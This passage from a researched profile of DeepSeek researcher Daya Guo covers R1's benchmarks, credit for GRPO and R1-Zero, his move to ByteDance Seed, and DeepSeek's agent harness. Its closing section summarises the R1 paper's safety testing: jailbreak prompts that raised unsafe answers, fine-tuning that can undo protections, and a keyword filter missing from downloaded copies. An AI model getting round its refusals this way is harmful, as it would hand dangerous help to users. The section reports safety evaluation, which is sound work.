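| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
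| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a judge model prefers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The first stage made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, a decline DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss on AIME. R1 was far more useful than R1-Zero for ordinary requests and better at programming contests, but it still scored lower on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions.

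DeepSeek mainly compared R1 with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 97.3% against 96.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

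R1 gained less in software engineering. It fixed 49.2% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Checking fixes takes a long time, so the team did little reinforcement learning on such problems.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, a technique called distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME. When the team instead gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which had worked much better on the larger DeepSeek-V3-Base, it reached only 47.0%.

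### Whether the ability was new

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it has. DeepSeekMath had shown only the second effect. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found the same pattern in several model families. The trained versions did better with one attempt per question, but the base models solved more questions when given many attempts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning. They also argued that GRPO itself encourages long wrong answers, because it divides an answer's penalty by the answer's length. In the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter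 model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. These results are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing skills and longer, broader training can add to them. In its January 2026 revision of the R1 paper, DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that reinforcement learning unlocks it.

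### What Guo did

Guo's name comes first in every version of the paper, but this isn't evidence of how much he contributed. DeepSeek lists the 18 core contributors alphabetically by given name, and "Daya" comes before "Dejian". In January 2025 a few names were out of order, with Peiyi Wang ninth. The Nature supplement and the revised paper list all 18 in strict alphabetical order, with Wang fifth and Guo still first. In Japanese, Nature Asia attributed the work to "Zhen Zhang and colleagues", apparently because Zhang's name comes last, but the corresponding author is Liang Wenfeng.

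The Nature supplement names the core contributors without saying what each did. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* does say, in a statement of individual contributions:

| Person | Work credited in the statement |
|---|---|
| Daya Guo | Created R1-Zero with Wang, in equal parts; helped keep reinforcement learning stable in mixture-of-experts models; oversaw the final training phase with Zhibin Gou and Ruoyu Zhang |
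| Peiyi Wang | Created R1-Zero with Guo, in equal parts; refined GRPO with Runxin Xu; co-led work on general tasks and on reasoning outside mathematics and code |
| Junxiao Song | Proposed GRPO and wrote its first implementation; introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics; co-led the mathematics work |
| Zhihong Shao | Co-led the mathematics work with Gou and Song; helped choose the training data; helped show the value of the large clip setting, which Gou had proposed |

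The statement credits Wang and Guo with jointly showing that rewarding only the outcome leads a model to develop long chains of reasoning, and says this work "laid the foundation for R1". This is the strongest evidence of Guo's importance to the project, though it is the company's own account and does not separate his share from Wang's. Qihao Zhu, Z.F. Wu and Dejian Yang led the work on R1's programming tasks. The statement does not mention Guo in connection with that work, although code had been his field for years.

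Song's claim to GRPO is well supported. Palomar, who supervised Song's doctorate, credited him with it in January 2025, almost a year before DeepSeek published the statement. Tech Buzz China's *SONG Junxiao (宋俊潇)* (2026) also calls him the inventor. But Palomar also credits Song with the training that made fine-tuning unnecessary, which is the central idea of R1-Zero and which the statement attributes to Wang and Guo. He credits Song with the distilled models too, though the statement says Gou led that work. Palomar's profile page, *Junxiao Song*, repeats these claims and notes that DeepSeek-R1 helped prepare the biography, so the extra ones may be the model's embellishments.

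Yu Wu, who heads DeepSeek's alignment team, credits that team with both GRPO and R1-Zero. That could be right if Song, Wang and Guo belonged to it, but the statement does not include people's teams. It lists Wu as a co-lead of the data labelling and of the work on general tasks and other reasoning, not of GRPO or R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's papers do not support some press reports that Guo invented GRPO. The statement credits Song with proposing it and Wang, Xu and Gou with later improving it. Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) more accurately calls Guo a lead researcher on R1.

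## The move to ByteDance and his public views, 2025–2026

Guo left DeepSeek in March 2026, two months after the company revised the R1 paper to credit him with co-creating R1-Zero. He was rumoured to be going to Baidu or ByteDance. On 16 April the Chinese business outlet LatePost (晚点) reported that he had joined Seed, ByteDance's research division for large AI models. Wang (2026) relayed the story for Bloomberg in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* and noted that LatePost had not named its sources.

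The fullest account of the move came six months later, in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员*, a commentary on DeepSeek's new product department. According to 钛媒体, the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) confirmed in April, through several sources, that Guo was at ByteDance. Press reports described him as one of Seed's leads for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. They put him at grade L8 on the company's scale. 钛媒体, citing LatePost, also reports that Guo began to think about leaving in the second half of 2025, and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all tried to recruit him. Alibaba reportedly offered to put him in charge of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

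LatePost reported that his total pay could average 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied the figure the same day and said everyone Seed hires gets the same pay structure of cash and options that vest over four years (Yicai Global, 2026).

Li objected to the pay figure but not to the claim that Guo had been hired, so the move itself is well established. Press reports are the only source for Guo's title, his grade and the competing offers.

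Guo was one of several well-known researchers who left DeepSeek within about half a year. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, also names Luo Fuli, who went to the phone maker Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan, who went to Tencent, and Ruan Chong, who went to a self-driving company. All three had co-authored DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with Guo. Judging by the contributor lists of DeepSeek's papers, 冯 still considers turnover among its core researchers fairly low. News of departures then became rare as DeepSeek raised outside investment for the first time and gave staff stock options. Guo had left before most of that happened.

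### The reported reason

According to a commentary in 钛媒体, Guo left because he believed in agents, DeepSeek gave them a low priority, and ByteDance would pay him to work only on agents. 钛媒体 quotes neither Guo nor anyone who had talked to him, and later says only that his disagreement with DeepSeek "may" have been over agents.

The explanation fits his work. R1 answers a question in one long reply, whereas an agent that repairs software has to open files, run the program, read the error message and try again. The R1 team had done little reinforcement learning on such problems. In the Nature version of the paper, the team also wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, a limitation they expected to fix with more reinforcement learning. After working on R1 in 2024 and 2025, Guo could easily have seen agents as the next problem.

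It also fits, at least partly, what is known of DeepSeek at the time. *DeepSeek Before V4*, a summary of the company's culture and plans, lists agent products among the things DeepSeek was not aggressively pursuing, although its V3.2 model had improved at agent tasks. ByteDance, by contrast, began reorganising its agent and coding teams in early 2026, and LatePost reported that its next model would focus on agents.

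But DeepSeek was already changing course in the month Guo left. On 24 March it advertised 17 jobs, including an agent algorithm researcher, an agent data evaluator and an agent infrastructure engineer, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). If LatePost is right that Guo had been considering leaving since 2025, the advertisements came too late to be evidence against the reported reason. However, they make it unlikely that DeepSeek still gave agents low priority when he left.

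### DeepSeek's agent work after he left

In May DeepSeek hired Cui Tianyi (崔添翼) to build its Harness team. A harness is software that turns a language model into an agent by passing it instructions, running the tools it calls and returning the results. Cui had won medals in programming contests and then spent almost nine years in quantitative trading on Wall Street, including at the firm Jane Street.

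The team released DeepSeek Harness as open-source software on 13 August. Almost every part of it, including the model, is a plug-in that developers can replace. By mid-October the project had about 250,000 stars on GitHub. 钛媒体 describes a test in which the software company Composio ran 30 office-software tasks through different harnesses using the same model. DeepSeek Harness and Anthropic's Claude Code did about equally well, completing 20 and 19 tasks respectively, but DeepSeek Harness used about 89,000 tokens per task, compared with 650,000 for Claude Code.

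On 16 October DeepSeek merged its Harness, website, app and developer platform teams into a product department under Cui. Two weeks later the Harness team published a prototype of a "Super-agent", which works on several tasks at once and stays available between them. 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, gives the example of a user who picks one plan in a chat and switches to another in a GitHub comment. The agent should connect the two messages without being told to. In the team's tests it finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7, clearly faster than a single session that could call on helper agents. However, it used more tokens, and the tasks were artificial and run in a simplified setting.

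It seems doubtful that Guo would be running the product department had he stayed at DeepSeek, a possibility 钛媒体 raises. Cui's team built its harness without training a new model, and Cui now also manages product design and engineering. Guo has spent his career training models, and Alibaba reportedly offered him a training post too. More plausibly, DeepSeek lost someone who would have trained its models to act as agents, work that a better harness doesn't replace.

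### His place at Seed

Seed has about 1,000 people and was working on agents before Guo joined. Qin Yujia (秦禹嘉), who joined in July 2024 through a recruitment scheme for new PhDs, had worked on UI-TARS, an agent that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In 2026, ByteDance released two language models, Seed2.0 and Seed2.1, both with improvements in coding and agent tasks.

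In August, Seed merged the teams that prepare pre-training data, moved some of its reinforcement-learning researchers into a department called Horizon RL, and split post-training in two. Qin took charge of the half that covers office work, coding and agents, and Zhu Wenjia (朱文佳), a long-serving ByteDance manager, took charge of the half that covers conversation. This account comes from 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, published on 1 December, which does not mention Guo when describing the reorganisation.

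It is unclear what Guo now leads. He could be working under Qin, whose department covers the subject Guo was reportedly hired for, or in Horizon RL, which matches his experience. In November 冯 called him one of the agent leads, but the sentence was about his hiring in April, so it is weak evidence of his position after August.

There is also little public information about his research at Seed. In June 2026 his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, listed seven papers, the newest from January, before he left DeepSeek. None of the press accounts of his move connects him with a particular Seed model or paper. Two months into a new job would have been early for a paper, and companies often don't publish work on their main models.

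### What he has said in public

Guo has said little in public beyond his papers. While at DeepSeek, he said his long-term goal was to develop artificial general intelligence, to change how computers interact with people and handle complex tasks. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but he did not define it or say when he expected such AI to exist. His mention of complex tasks is consistent with an interest in agents, but it is too general to confirm why he changed jobs.

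Answering questions on X around the start of February 2025, when R1 was in the news worldwide, Guo wrote that training R1-Zero and R1 took about two to three weeks and began after the release of DeepSeek-V3. V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, 25 days later, which leaves just enough time for this. DeepSeek's report on V3 had already mentioned a model called R1, which Guo explained was a smaller predecessor. His figure excludes the experiments with that predecessor and the pre-training of V3, so it understates what R1 took to develop.

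On 1 February, during the Lunar New Year holiday, he wrote that he was most excited by watching R1-Zero's performance curve keep rising, and that he could feel the power of reinforcement learning. Chinese technology media reported the posts within a day or so. His remark about the curve suggests that R1-Zero was still training after its release, which may be why its AIME score is higher in later versions of the paper than in the first.

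In these posts, Guo expresses confidence in a method he had helped to prove, but he does not predict where it will lead. He has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or governance.

### Safety in the R1 paper

The Nature version of the R1 paper discusses safety in an ethics statement and a long section of the supplement. A large team wrote both together, so neither can be taken as Guo's personal view. Gibney reported that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to the referees' comments.

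The ethics statement describes two dangers. The first is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. A jailbroken R1 might give a plan for making explosives, and its better reasoning could make that plan more workable. The second comes from publishing the model, because anyone can then fine-tune it, which can undo its protections.

In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid harmful answers. The team had people label answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, then trained a reward model on the labels. Guo helped oversee the final phase of training, but he is not specifically credited with the safety work in the contribution statement.

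The supplement reports four kinds of test:

- On six public safety benchmarks, R1 did about as well as other leading models on most. It was clearly weaker on HarmBench, partly because it would write out copyrighted song lyrics when asked.
- DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 kinds of harm, such as discrimination and crime.
- The team translated safety questions into 50 languages to see whether the model was less careful in some of them. With DeepSeek's filter switched on, R1 came close to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the comparison.
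- The team combined its questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts. Unsafe answers became much more common, and the open models, R1 and Alibaba's Qwen, proved more vulnerable than the closed ones.

DeepSeek concluded that R1 on its own was moderately safe, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and that the filter raised its safety to a high standard. The filter compares each exchange with a list of risky keywords and sends any match to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. Because the filter runs on DeepSeek's own service, anyone who downloads R1 gets only the moderately safe version. The team advises developers who offer R1 to the public to add a similar filter.
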